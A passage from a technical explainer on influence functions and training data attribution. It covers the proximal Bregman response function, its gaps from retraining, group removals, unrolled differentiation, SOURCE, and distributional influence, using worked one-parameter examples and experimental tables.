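½(θ − 2.5)² − ¼ × ½(θ − 6)² + 0.05 × (θ − 2.5)²

The slope is zero when 0.85 × (θ − 2.5) = −0.875, so θ moves by about −1.03, to 1.47. The linearised version replaces the removed loss with its tangent at 2.5, which changes the equation to 1.1 × (θ − 2.5) = −0.875, so θ moves by about −0.80, to 1.70. The two coefficients differ by 0.25, the curvature of the loss for the target 6, because the linearised version does not subtract that curvature. The classical influence estimate differs from a Newton step for the same reason.

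Retraining without the target 6 ends at 2, a move of −0.5 from the stopped model. This move combines a rise of 0.5 from finishing the training and a fall of 1 from removing the target. The PBRF leaves out the first effect, so its move of −1.03 is much closer to the −1 from removal alone. The closeness is partly luck, because two other effects offset each other. The loss on the target 6 is steeper at 2.5 than at 3, which makes the PBRF's move larger, and the damping makes it smaller. Without damping, the move would be −1.17.

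### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues use a chain like this to explain why influence estimates differ from the results of retraining. Each row below changes one thing from the row above, and the last column gives the resulting θ in the one-parameter model.

| Procedure | Name of the difference from the row above | θ |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the original starting point without the example | | 2.00 |
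| Retrain from the trained parameters instead | Warm-start gap | 2.00 |
| Add a penalty on movement of the parameters | Proximity gap | 2.06 |
| Replace the training loss with the output penalty (PBRF) | Non-convergence gap | 1.47 |
| Linearise the PBRF | Linearisation error | 1.70 |
| Invert the matrix only approximately | Solver error | 1.70 |

The first three differences are "gaps" because each is the difference between the answers to two different questions. Only the last two are errors in computing the PBRF. The warm-start gap is zero here because the loss has a single minimum, unlike a deep network's loss. The proximity gap comes from damping. For quadratic losses, stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as penalising movement, so the penalised version resembles briefly training the finished model further. The solver is usually an iterative algorithm, such as LiSSA,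 that stops before its answer is exact.

Bae and colleagues trained each network, picked 20 training examples at random, and ran all six procedures for each example. When they retrained from scratch, they started from the original run's initial parameters and used the same batch order for the length of that run. They measured each difference as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. The table below shows some of the results. Output scales differ between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

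| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
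| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The three gaps dominated in every neural network tested, but their order varied. For multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks), the warm-start and non-convergence gaps were nearly equal on three datasets, and the warm-start gap was by far the largest on FashionMNIST. It was also the largest gap for the autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Among the MNIST image networks, the warm-start gap accounted for almost the whole discrepancy in AlexNet, while the non-convergence gap was the largest in VGG13 and ResNet-20. For the small transformer language model, which trained for only ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest by a small margin. The linearisation and solver errors were no longer negligible in that model.

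The tiny linearisation errors are unsurprising, because the PBRF and its linearised version both start at θₛ and are penalised for moving away from it. Neither can move far when only one example among thousands changes, whereas the retrained models have no such penalty.

Correlations avoid this problem of scale, and they were also higher for the PBRF than for retraining. Across five networks on MNIST, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.81 to 0.99 when the actual changes came from the PBRF, −0.28 to 0.51 when they came from retraining from the trained parameters, and −0.55 to 0.45 when they came from retraining from scratch. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, from 0.99 for the multilayer perceptron and AlexNet to about 0.77 for VGG13 and ResNet-20 and 0.52 for LeNet. All these figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 removals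 per network. Using the true Hessian instead of G made little difference for multilayer perceptrons on four datasets, where the Pearson correlations with the PBRF were still 0.85 to 0.98.

In an appendix experiment that is more informative about data, Bae and colleagues continued training each multilayer perceptron twice from θₛ, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. In the one-parameter model, this would compare 3 with 2 and recover the full effect of −1. The procedure uses the real training loss and has no Bregman term, yet influence estimates correlated with its results at 0.52 to 0.92 over the four datasets, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary retraining from the trained parameters. So at least in these small networks, much of the disagreement came from the extra training, and the estimates partly predicted how removing an example affects subsequent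 training.

Varying one setting at a time on MNIST gave results that mostly fit the theory. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) reduced all five differences. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors, which brought the estimate closer to the PBRF, but it also widened the proximity gap, which moved the PBRF further from retraining. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error.

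Later researchers have largely adopted this reading. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the PBRF its own subsection. Choi and colleagues list studies that use it as the reference for judging approximate solvers and studies that use it for large language models, along with an extension to removing edges from graphs. However, *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) states that influence functions often approximate the PBRF but that there is "no universal consensus" on how to interpret them in neural networks.

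### Removing groups

*Groups Don't Move as One*, published in October 2026, examines the sharp rise in linearisation error for large removals. Choi and colleagues extend the PBRF to a group by replacing ε × ℓₖ(θ) with ε times the sum of the group's losses and leaving both penalties unchanged. The linearised solution is then the sum of the members' individual influence estimates.

They prove that this sum is also a kind of average. Each example in a group of m is represented by the parameter change it would cause if its gradient counted m times. The group's estimate is the centroid of these m points, with distance measured by the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. The centroid doesn't measure spread, so a predicted change near zero could come from members that all have little effect or from strong effects that cancel. Choi and colleagues measure the spread with Bregman information, which for a given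 query equals half the variance of the members' influence scores.

One linear response fails because removing a group also removes its curvature, more in some directions than in others. Suppose some members push the model along a direction in which the group supplies half the curvature, and the rest push along an independent direction in which it supplies a tenth. Ignoring damping, the first part of the response should be multiplied by 2 and the second by about 1.11, so no single multiplier corrects both. The one-parameter model has only one direction, so one multiplier is enough. Removing 3 and 6 from the model stopped at 2.5 gives a summed estimate of −0.91 and a PBRF of −1.67, and multiplying the sum by 1.83 removes the error.

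The proposed correction divides the group into clusters of examples with similar gradients and uses each cluster's predicted response as a direction. It then chooses a multiplier for each cluster by minimising a version of the objective that includes the curvature of the removed losses. Choi and colleagues tested it on 100 random groups and 100 queries per model. The table gives the median R², the share of the variation in the PBRF's loss changes that the predictions explain, with no rescaling to improve the fit.

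| Model and share of data removed | Sum of influences | One multiplier | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dog and fish images, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The plain sum already ranked the groups almost perfectly, with median rank correlations of at least 0.984, so the correction mainly improves the predicted sizes. The single multiplier produced most of the gain in the two neural networks, while the second cluster made the larger difference in logistic regression. Choi and colleagues also tried solving the corrected objective over all parameters, without restricting the curvature to clusters. Where they tried it, this did better still, reaching 0.990 for logistic regression and 0.999 on MNIST.

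Clusters can differ greatly in size. In one MNIST group of 6,000 images, the algorithm separated 5,997 from the other 3, and the two clusters had opposite effects on several digit classes. Across the 100 MNIST groups, leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution reduced the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636. Bregman information also tracked the squared error of the plain sum, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.87 when 1% of the data was removed. The correlations fell below 0.15 when 50% was removed, so Bregman information is a useful warning of large errors only for small groups.

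These results confirm, on larger training sets and for whole groups, the match between the formula and the PBRF found in 2022. But the neural network experiments used damping of about 0.1 and 0.3, at least a hundred times the 0.001 used in most of the 2022 experiments, and heavier damping makes a close match easier to get. Choi and colleagues did not compare any prediction with the result of retraining.

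### Is the PBRF worth knowing?

People became interested in influence functions because they wanted to know how training data affect a model, not because they wanted to compute the PBRF. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) describes the usual hope of finding the examples responsible for a prediction, removing or editing them, and retraining to correct the prediction. The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* objects that the PBRF does not show how training data affect a model. The post reports finding almost no outside evidence, beyond plausible-looking examples and the detection of wrong labels, that influence functions reveal how data affect a network's behaviour. It recommends using them to form hypotheses about datasets rather than to predict the results of changing them. A later edit added one successful prediction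 about language models.

Using the PBRF as a test is also somewhat circular. Its derivative is the damped formula, so the two must agree for a small enough change. A high correlation shows that the change was small and the solver accurate, but not that either quantity is useful. The test still helps people designing algorithms, because a poor match with retraining could mean either that the solver failed or that the influence estimate and retraining measure different things.

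Bae and colleagues reply that the practical uses of influence functions rarely depend on exact retraining. Someone debugging a model wants to know which training examples its current predictions depend on, which is a question about local sensitivity. They tested this by giving random labels to 10% of a small MNIST training set and ranking examples by self-influence, the estimated effect of removing an example on the loss for that same example. The top 20% of the PBRF's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions also did far better than random checking, the only baseline. Mislabelled examples tend to have large losses and large gradients, so sorting by loss might have worked as well.

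Another defence is that the PBRF is well defined when retraining isn't. Retraining gives different results with different seeds, which could by itself explain some of the poor correlations. Fixing the seed doesn't fully solve this. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* reports experiments with BERT and a ResNet in which batch order and dropout were fixed and only the weight on some of the data changed. The retrained parameters still moved apart exponentially as training continued. The PBRF avoids this divergence by penalising it.

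But the PBRF depends on λ, and a question about data doesn't determine which λ to use. In the one-parameter model, raising the damping from 0.1 to 1 reduces the PBRF's move from −1.03 to −0.5. The forum post reports that Roger Grosse, one of the PBRF's inventors, had found that the exact value matters little in practice, which is reassuring but informal evidence. The PBRF also isn't guaranteed to give a unique answer for a full removal in a nonlinear network, because the proof of uniqueness covers only ε = 0.

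The defence based on local sensitivity is convincing for debugging a finished model, but much weaker for deciding what to include in the next training run. The 2022 paper's only direct evidence on that question is the two-stage experiment, which covers only small networks. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that learning an example and later being pushed to lose it is not the same as never having learned it. The difference is clearest for examples that the model fits exactly under squared error. Like the classical formula, the PBRF predicts no change for them, even if they shaped the parameters throughout training.

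## Influence as the derivative of the whole training run

The PBRF describes a change to a finished model, so it leaves out whatever an example contributed earlier in training. Another account defines influence as the derivative of the final parameters with respect to an example's weight throughout the run. Training is a sequence of updates, each of which depends on the current parameters and the weights of the examples. If every update is differentiable, the final parameters are a differentiable function of those weights, even if training didn't converge or the loss has many minima. Unrolled differentiation computes the derivative by working through the run one step at a time.

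### The recursion

Gradient descent with step size η repeatedly moves the parameters by −η times the gradient of the loss. With the weight on example k lowered by ε, the update is

θₜ₊₁(ε) = θₜ(ε) − η × [∇L(θₜ(ε)) − ε × ∇ℓₖ(θₜ(ε))]

Let rₜ be the derivative of θₜ(ε) with respect to ε at ε = 0, and let Hₜ be the Hessian at θₜ. Differentiating the update in the same way as the classical derivation gives

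rₜ₊₁ = (I − η × Hₜ) × rₜ + η × ∇ℓₖ(θₜ)

The starting parameters don't depend on the data, so r₀ = 0.

The last term is the direct effect of giving the example less weight in the current step. The first term carries forward the effects of earlier steps. If two runs differ by a small amount in a direction with curvature h, their gradients differ by h times that amount, and the next step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. Differences therefore fade quickly where curvature is high, fade slowly where it is low, and grow where it is negative.

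In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a random batch of B examples. Hₜ is then the Hessian of the batch's loss, and the last term appears only when the batch contains example k. That term is multiplied by N/B, which keeps its average at η × ∇ℓₖ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues observe that, with independent batches, the pair (θₜ, rₜ) is a Markov chain, meaning its next value depends only on its current value and the new batch. They use this to study where the response ends up after a long run.

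### The one-parameter model, step by step

Take the targets 1, 2, 3 and 6 again, with a step size of 0.1, and start the run at the optimum, θ = 3. The parameter stays there, so the gradient for the target 6 is −3 at every step. The curvature is 1, which makes the recursion rₜ₊₁ = 0.9 × rₜ − 0.3. Its solution is

rₜ = −3 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

The response approaches −3, the value that the influence function gives directly. A run that starts at θ = 0 approaches the same limit by a different path.

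| Steps | Response, run started at 3 | Response, run started at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| 10 | −1.95 | −3.12 |
| 20 | −2.64 | −3.45 |
| 50 | −2.98 | −3.07 |
| 100 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

The run from 0 overshoots because the parameter starts further from 6, which makes the target's early gradients larger. Their effect takes several dozen steps to fade.

After 17 steps, this run also passes through θ = 2.5, the stopping point in the previous section. The classical account gives no derivative there, but the unrolled response is −3.44, which predicts that removing the target 6 changes θ by −0.86. Repeating the 17 steps without that target, with the weights of the other three unchanged, gives θ = 1.47, a change of −1.03. The prediction underestimates the size of the change because it is still linear in ε. (The PBRF also gave 1.47, but only because of the damping chosen for it.)

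### What the calculation costs

Researchers can run the recursion forwards, alongside training. Each step then needs one product of the Hessian with a vector, and memory use doesn't grow with the length of the run. But every training example needs its own response, which is as large as the model. For a million parameters and 50,000 examples, that means storing 50 billion numbers. Momentum and Adam optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, so the calculation must also track the derivatives of those averages when they are used.

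The backward calculation starts with the measurement gradient at the end of training and multiplies it by each I − η × Hₜ in reverse order. At each step, the dot product of the result with an example's gradient gives that step's contribution to the example's influence. One backward pass therefore computes the influence of every training example for one query. But the pass needs the parameters from every step of training. Storing them all for a million parameters and 100,000 steps means storing 100 billion numbers, though the researcher can store fewer and recompute the rest.

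Hara, Nitanda and Maehara applied the backward calculation to networks in 2019, in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. Their largest exact calculation was for a model with 300,000 parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* still described it as the largest known in 2024. For larger models, they ran the calculation back through only the last epoch (one pass through the training data), which leaves out the effect of removing an example from the start of training. MAGIC, a 2025 method by Ilyas and Engstrom, computes exact derivatives for larger models.

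### Why stopping early acts like damping

Suppose the curvature h and the example's gradient g stay constant for T steps. The recursion then gives

r = g × (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ) / h

When ηh is small, this is close to g × (1 − e^(−ηTh)) / h. In a steep direction the exponential is close to zero, which leaves g/h, the influence function. In a nearly flat direction the response is about ηT × g, because training has only had time to move the parameters that far. A damped influence function, g/(h + λ), has the same two limits if λ = 1/(ηT). The table compares the two formulas for g = 1 and ηT = 10.

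| Curvature | Undamped inverse | Unrolled response | Damped inverse, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The damped value is at most about 23% smaller in magnitude than the unrolled one, and the gap is widest at intermediate curvatures. For example, after 10 steps in the one-parameter model with λ = 1, the damped value is −1.5 and the unrolled value is −1.95.

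*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* offers this as another justification for the damped formula. Unlike the classical account and the PBRF, it also makes the choice of λ less arbitrary, because λ should be smaller when training is longer or the steps are larger. Because the argument assumes constant curvature, it suggests a scale for λ in a real network rather than an exact value.

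The algorithm that Koh and Liang used to apply the inverse Hessian repeats almost the same recursion, with the Hessian fixed at its final value. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, point out that stopping this algorithm early also acts as damping, mainly in directions of low curvature. They found those directions essential for good influence estimates. Stopping too early therefore adds damping unrelated to how long the network trained.

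### Directions without curvature

In a flat direction, the recursion multiplies the old response by 1, so the response doesn't fade. Suppose an example's gradient in some direction is −1 for the first five steps and zero afterwards. With a step size of 0.1 and zero curvature, the response reaches −0.5 at step 5 and stays there for the rest of the run. With curvature 1, it is −0.41 at step 5 and −0.004 at step 50. The response in a flat direction is η times the sum of the example's past gradients in that direction, and we can't recover it from the final parameters alone.

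Some cheaper methods treat every direction this way. Hydra, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, sets the Hessian to zero in the unrolled derivative. The response is then just the step size times the sum of the example's gradients. TracIn, published by Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, also leaves out curvature, but it estimates how much the example's own updates changed the measurement during training. At each step this is approximately

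η × ∇m(θₜ) · ∇ℓₖ(θₜ)

In practice, TracIn sums these products over a few saved checkpoints. Unlike Hydra, it evaluates the measurement gradient and the example's gradient at the same point in training, so it differs from the unrolled derivative with H = 0.

Without curvature, the total can grow without limit. In the run that starts at 3, the response after t steps is −0.3t, so it reaches −3 after 10 steps and −15 after 50, while the true derivative never falls below −3. This error matters less for ranking examples if the omitted factors are similar for all of them. TracIn has done well at finding mislabelled data and choosing data for fine-tuning, though its connection to retraining is unclear. In a comparison on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* found that an accurate Hessian was important for good predictions.

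### When the influence function is the limit

Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that the pattern in the one-parameter model holds much more generally. Their theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps, in runs where the parameters approach the set of local minima (here, points with zero gradient and no negative curvature). With probability one, the response approaches the form

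H⁺ × ∇ℓₖ(θ*) + a vector in the flat directions

where θ* is a local minimum and H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian there. The pseudoinverse inverts every nonzero curvature and leaves the zero ones at zero. The theorem doesn't determine the vector in the flat directions, which depends on the path of training and may never settle. If the run heads for a saddle point instead, where some curvature is negative, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to diverge.

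The theorem has six assumptions:

- A1: The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the removed example's loss are bounded, and both change at most in proportion to the distance moved.
- A2: The step sizes are positive, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite. Steps of 1/t satisfy this.
- A3: The parameters and the response stay bounded throughout the run.
- A4: At every local minimum, the removed example's gradient has no component in a flat direction.
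- A5: All the nonzero curvatures at the minima exceed some fixed positive number.
- A6: Near the minima, gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges uniformly to a minimum. It does so quickly enough that the remaining distance, added up over time, has a finite bound.

The proof first replaces the random updates with gradient flow. The response then follows the equation

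dr/dt = −H × r + ∇ℓₖ

As the parameters settle, H and ∇ℓₖ approach constants. In a direction with curvature h > 0, the response moves towards ∇ℓₖ/h, and its distance from that value shrinks roughly like e^(−ht). A6 ensures that the disturbances from the parameters' remaining movement have a finite total, so they can't make the response diverge. In a flat direction, the response isn't drawn towards any value. The last part of the proof returns to stochastic gradient descent. Because the steps shrink, the noise from random batches averages out, and late in training the updates stay close to gradient flow over any fixed stretch of time.

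The theorem doesn't need convexity or a unique minimum, so it suits deep networks much better than the classical derivation does. Several of its assumptions are still doubtful in practice. A2 describes an endless run, but real runs stop after a fixed number of steps and often use a different optimiser. A3 fails for a classifier that separates its training data perfectly and has no weight decay, because cross-entropy keeps pushing its parameters outwards. A1 fails for networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. Taken literally, A1 also fails for the one-parameter model, where the gradient θ − 6 is unbounded, but it would probably be enough for the bounds to hold in the region the run visits.

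A4 holds automatically when a flat direction comes from a symmetry that the training loss and the example's loss share. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. But a direction can also be flat because two examples have opposite slopes that cancel in the total loss. Removing one example would leave the other's slope uncancelled, and the response would grow forever.

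Even if A5 holds, the positive lower bound on curvature may be so small that no practical run comes near the theorem's limit. Wang and colleagues note that the curvatures of trained networks typically span a very wide range. In the damping table, the direction with curvature 0.001 has covered only 1% of the way to its influence-function value. A6 is the hardest assumption to check in a network. The loss ¼θ⁴ violates it, because under gradient flow the distance to the minimum at zero shrinks like 1/√(2t), too slowly for the remaining distances to have a finite sum.

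### Where the limit is exact

Mlodozeniec and colleagues state that in generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the response has no component in the flat directions at any point in training. The response starts at zero, and each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector. Flat directions are perpendicular to every input vector in the training set, so the gradients never add a flat component.

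This settles the ambiguity in the two-parameter model that outputs a + b. Every gradient step changes a and b equally, so the response of each parameter to removing the target 6 tends to −1.5. The even split follows from the training algorithm, whereas in the classical account it was only a convention.

The unrolled derivative can mispredict the effect of removing an example entirely, even when training converges exactly. Suppose a parameter depends on only one example, with target 6 and loss ½(θ − 6)², and training starts at zero with steps of 0.1. After 50 steps the parameter is at 5.97. Without the example it would still be at zero, but the unrolled derivative predicts a change of just −0.17, and this prediction shrinks towards zero as training continues. Giving the example slightly less weight only delays the fit, whereas removing it prevents the fit. Unrolling therefore doesn't solve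 the problem of examples that a network fits exactly, at least in directions where those examples supply all the curvature.

The derivative also keeps every other example in its original place in the run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that actually removing an example while keeping the batch size fixed shifts later examples to different steps, so the run can reach a different minimum even with the same random seed. They prefer to interpret the formula as a prediction about the distribution of trained models, and support this interpretation with a separate theorem on transport maps.

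### A test on concrete

Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked their theorem on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting concrete strength from eight inputs. They computed the exact unrolled response during training and compared its predictions with those of the influence function. The correlation rose as training went on and reached about 90% late in the run. It was higher with smaller steps, as the theorem suggests, because small steps follow gradient flow more closely.

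They also found that only a tiny part of the measurement gradient lay in the flat directions. The influence function omits the response in those directions, which can affect the measurement only through that part of the gradient. The effect could still be large if the response is large, but the high correlation suggests that it was small here. It may not be small for queries unlike the training data, because a parameter change that doesn't affect any training output will probably barely change the output on a similar query, but could change the output on an unusual one.

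The test is very small. The larger of the two networks the paper describes for this dataset has only about 34,000 parameters, and the standard run lasts 580 steps with batches of 32 examples. That run uses momentum and clips large gradients, neither of which the theorem covers, so the agreement is mild evidence that the result extends beyond plain stochastic gradient descent. But both sides of the comparison are predictions, so the correlation shows that one derivative approximates the other without showing that either predicts the effect of retraining.

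### SOURCE: unrolling in segments

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced a compromise in 2024 called SOURCE, which needs only a handful of checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. For segment j, let gⱼ be the example's average gradient, Hⱼ the average Hessian, and cⱼ the average step size times the number of steps. The segment adds a response of

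rⱼ = (I − e^(−cⱼ × Hⱼ)) × Hⱼ⁻¹ × gⱼ

This is the early-stopping formula from above, applied to every curvature at once. Each later segment then shrinks the responses from earlier ones by the factor Sⱼ = e^(−cⱼ × Hⱼ). With three segments, the total is

r = r₃ + S₃ × r₂ + S₃ × S₂ × r₁

and removing the example changes the parameters by about r/N. With one segment, SOURCE is close to a damped influence function that uses averages over the run instead of values from its end.

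The derivation also treats gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent, although they are dependent because consecutive steps start from nearly the same parameters. With these approximations, SOURCE estimates an average over random batch orders and doesn't require a record of when each example appeared. The implementation computes curvatures efficiently with EK-FAC, an approximation to the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The total computation is roughly that of an ordinary influence calculation times the number of checkpoints, which was six in most of the experiments.

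Segments let us study training in stages. Suppose the one-parameter model trains from 3 for 50 steps on the original four targets, then for 10 steps on new data with the same curvature. The response to the target 6 is −2.98 after the first stage, and the second stage multiplies it by 0.9¹⁰, leaving −1.04. SOURCE replaces 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 with e⁻¹ = 0.37, which gives almost the same answer. An ordinary influence function cannot represent the order of the stages. It can only pool the two datasets and treat the final parameters as optimal for the combined data.

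The 2024 experiments tested this on RotatedMNIST, which contains digits rotated by five angles, and on PACS, an image dataset with several visual styles. The networks trained first on all but one of the angles or styles, then on the remaining one. The task was to predict how removing first-stage data would affect the final model's outputs on second-stage test images. SOURCE achieved higher linear datamodeling scores (LDS) than influence functions in this setting.

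SOURCE also did better on unconverged models. These tests used networks trained for only three epochs on versions of Concrete and FashionMNIST with 30% of the data corrupted or relabelled. SOURCE scored highest, and influence functions scored below TracIn, although they had beaten TracIn on models trained close to convergence. In most of the unconverged and two-stage tests, SOURCE's scores from a single training run beat the other methods' averages over ten runs. SOURCE had the same advantage on unconverged linear models. Their loss has no separate valleys that could explain the difference, so stopping training early can by itself make influence functions less accurate.

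For models near convergence, where the theory predicts similar answers from SOURCE and influence functions, SOURCE still outperformed every other method tested when each used a single training run. With averages over ten runs, it did best on every task except CIFAR-10. Some of this gain may come from averaging over checkpoints, since the influence functions used only the final one. SOURCE was already effective with a single segment, and more segments usually improved it. In a separate test, the researchers removed the examples that each method ranked highest for a correctly classified test input and retrained the network. Removing SOURCE's choices caused more misclassifications than removing the other methods' choices, especially in the unconverged and two-stage settings. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

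## Influence as a map between distributions of trained models

Unrolled differentiation follows a single training run with its starting point and batch order fixed. A run on the same data with a different starting point or batch order ends at a different model and has a different derivative. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat each run's final model as a random draw from a distribution and try to predict how removing an example from the dataset changes that distribution. They call this task distributional training data attribution.

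### From one model to a distribution

Let μ be the distribution of trained parameters over random initializations and batch orders, and let μₖ be the distribution when we train without example k. We usually care about a measurement m of the model, not the parameters themselves. If we draw parameters from μ and compute m for each draw, the values follow a distribution called the pushforward of μ through m, written m#μ.

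A transport map is a function T that moves each sample of μ so that the moved samples follow μₖ, written T#μ = μₖ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues build an approximate map from the responses. They train several models on the full data, compute the response r for each one, and move each model by r/N. The moved models stand in for models retrained without the example. For long runs, the influence function can replace the unrolled response, except in the flat directions, by their convergence theorem from the previous section.

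The map only has to get the distribution right. In the earlier model with output θ², removing the target 6 moves the minima from ±1.73 to ±1.41, and the influence function predicts ±1.52. If the random starts are symmetric around zero, half the runs end at each minimum. If a run switches sides when we repeat it without the target, the prediction for that run is off by nearly 3. But if as many runs switch one way as the other, half of them still end at each minimum, and the predicted distribution is close to the true one.

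As we saw earlier, fixing the random seed doesn't avoid such switches. In downstream tests by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, influence functions were also better at predicting the distribution of trained models than at predicting the model trained from a fixed seed.

### Three ways to score a change in a distribution

In this framework, an example's influence is some measure of the difference between m#μ and m#μₖ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give three:

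- Mean influence is the average measurement with the example minus the average without it.
- Variance influence is the variance without the example minus the variance with it.
- Wasserstein influence is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. To compute it, pair the values of one distribution with the values of the other so that the average squared distance is as small as possible, then take the square root of that average.

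The one-parameter model shows how these can disagree if we stop training early. Runs that converge all end at the same point. Suppose the starting points follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1, and each run takes 10 steps of size 0.1. The final θ then has mean 3 and variance 0.12. The table shows what happens when we repeat the runs without one target and leave the weights of the others unchanged, using θ as the measurement.

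| Target removed | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.36 | +0.09 | 0.38 |
| 2 | +0.18 | +0.09 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.09 | 0.11 |
| 6 | −0.54 | +0.09 | 0.55 |

Removing the target 3 doesn't change the average model, so its mean influence is zero. But it lowers the curvature of the loss, which slows training and leaves the models more spread out. The variance rises from 0.12 to 0.21. The unrolled derivative predicts 0.20, and the influence formula, evaluated at each unfinished model, predicts 0.19. Both can predict a change in spread because the response differs from model to model. Averaging the responses first would give zero, and the predicted variance would not change.

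Mlodozeniec and colleagues show the same kind of disagreement in a regression with one input, where mean influence selects different examples than a criterion that responds to spread does. They also use the variance criterion on MNIST. In their experiments, they found training examples whose removal drastically changes the distribution of a measurement without necessarily changing its mean. The usual linear datamodeling score averages each measurement over seeds, so finding such examples does not improve a method's score.

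In the final version of the paper, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues add practical tests. Distributional scores improved data pruning for vision transformers, a type of image network. The researchers also used the method to find influential examples for diffusion models, which generate images.

Other researchers have tried to make the scores less dependent on the seed. *f-INE* (2025) treats influence estimation under random training as a hypothesis test. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of an example's score, relative to its mean, was on average 64% lower than for LESS, a gradient-based method for choosing fine-tuning data. Stability is useful but doesn't establish accuracy, since a score that depended only on an example's length would also be perfectly stable.

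### Theorem 3: the best small move at low temperature

The convergence theorem in the previous section starts from the training algorithm. Theorem 3 of Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead assumes a particular distribution of trained models and looks for the best map between the distributions before and after the change in the data. The original distribution is a Boltzmann distribution, and so is the perturbed one:

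p₀(θ) ∝ exp(−β × L(θ))

p_ε(θ) ∝ exp(−β × (L(θ) − ε × ℓₖ(θ)))

Parameters with low loss have high probability. The constant β is the inverse temperature. When it is small, the samples spread widely, and as it grows they gather around the global minima of the loss.

The theorem considers maps that move each sample only slightly:

T(θ) = θ + ε × r(θ)

Here r can be any smooth rule that assigns a direction and a distance to each θ. The best rule is the one that brings the moved samples closest to p_ε, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero when the distributions are equal and large when p puts samples where q has little density. As β goes to infinity, the best r at every global minimum is

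r(θ*) = H⁺ × ∇ℓₖ(θ*)

This is the influence function, with the pseudoinverse H⁺ in place of the inverse. L doesn't have to be convex or have a unique minimum.

To see why, expand the divergence between T#p₀ and p_ε in powers of ε. The terms proportional to ε cancel. The terms proportional to ε² give

KL/ε² ≈ (β/2) × E[rᵀ × H × r − 2 × ∇ℓₖ · r] + a stretching term + (β²/2) × Var(ℓₖ)

where E and Var are the mean and variance over p₀. The stretching term depends on how unevenly r moves neighbouring samples. It has no factor of β, so it becomes negligible at low temperature. The variance term doesn't depend on r. That leaves the bracket, which is a separate quadratic at each θ. At a minimum, where no curvature is negative, it is smallest when H × r = ∇ℓₖ, the same equation as in the classical derivation. It is also the linearised PBRF objective up to scale, with the exact Hessian and no damping.

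By the Laplace approximation, at low temperature p₀ near each minimum is close to a Gaussian centred there, with covariance H⁻¹/β in the directions that have curvature. The average of the bracket therefore depends only on r at the minima. Within one narrow Gaussian, the variance of ℓₖ is about ∇ℓₖᵀ × H⁺ × ∇ℓₖ/β, so the variance term is about (β/2) × ∇ℓₖᵀ × H⁺ × ∇ℓₖ. At the best r, the bracketed term equals minus this amount, so the two cancel and the mismatch left by the best map doesn't grow with β.

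This argument requires smooth losses and a Boltzmann distribution with finite total mass. The two-parameter model that outputs a + b fails the second condition because its valley of minima is infinitely long. The loss must also rise quadratically in every direction that isn't flat. As in the convergence theorem, the removed example's gradient must have no component along the flat directions at the minima, because otherwise the best move is infinite. The limits must be taken in order, with ε going to zero before β goes to infinity, and r must stay fixed as β grows.

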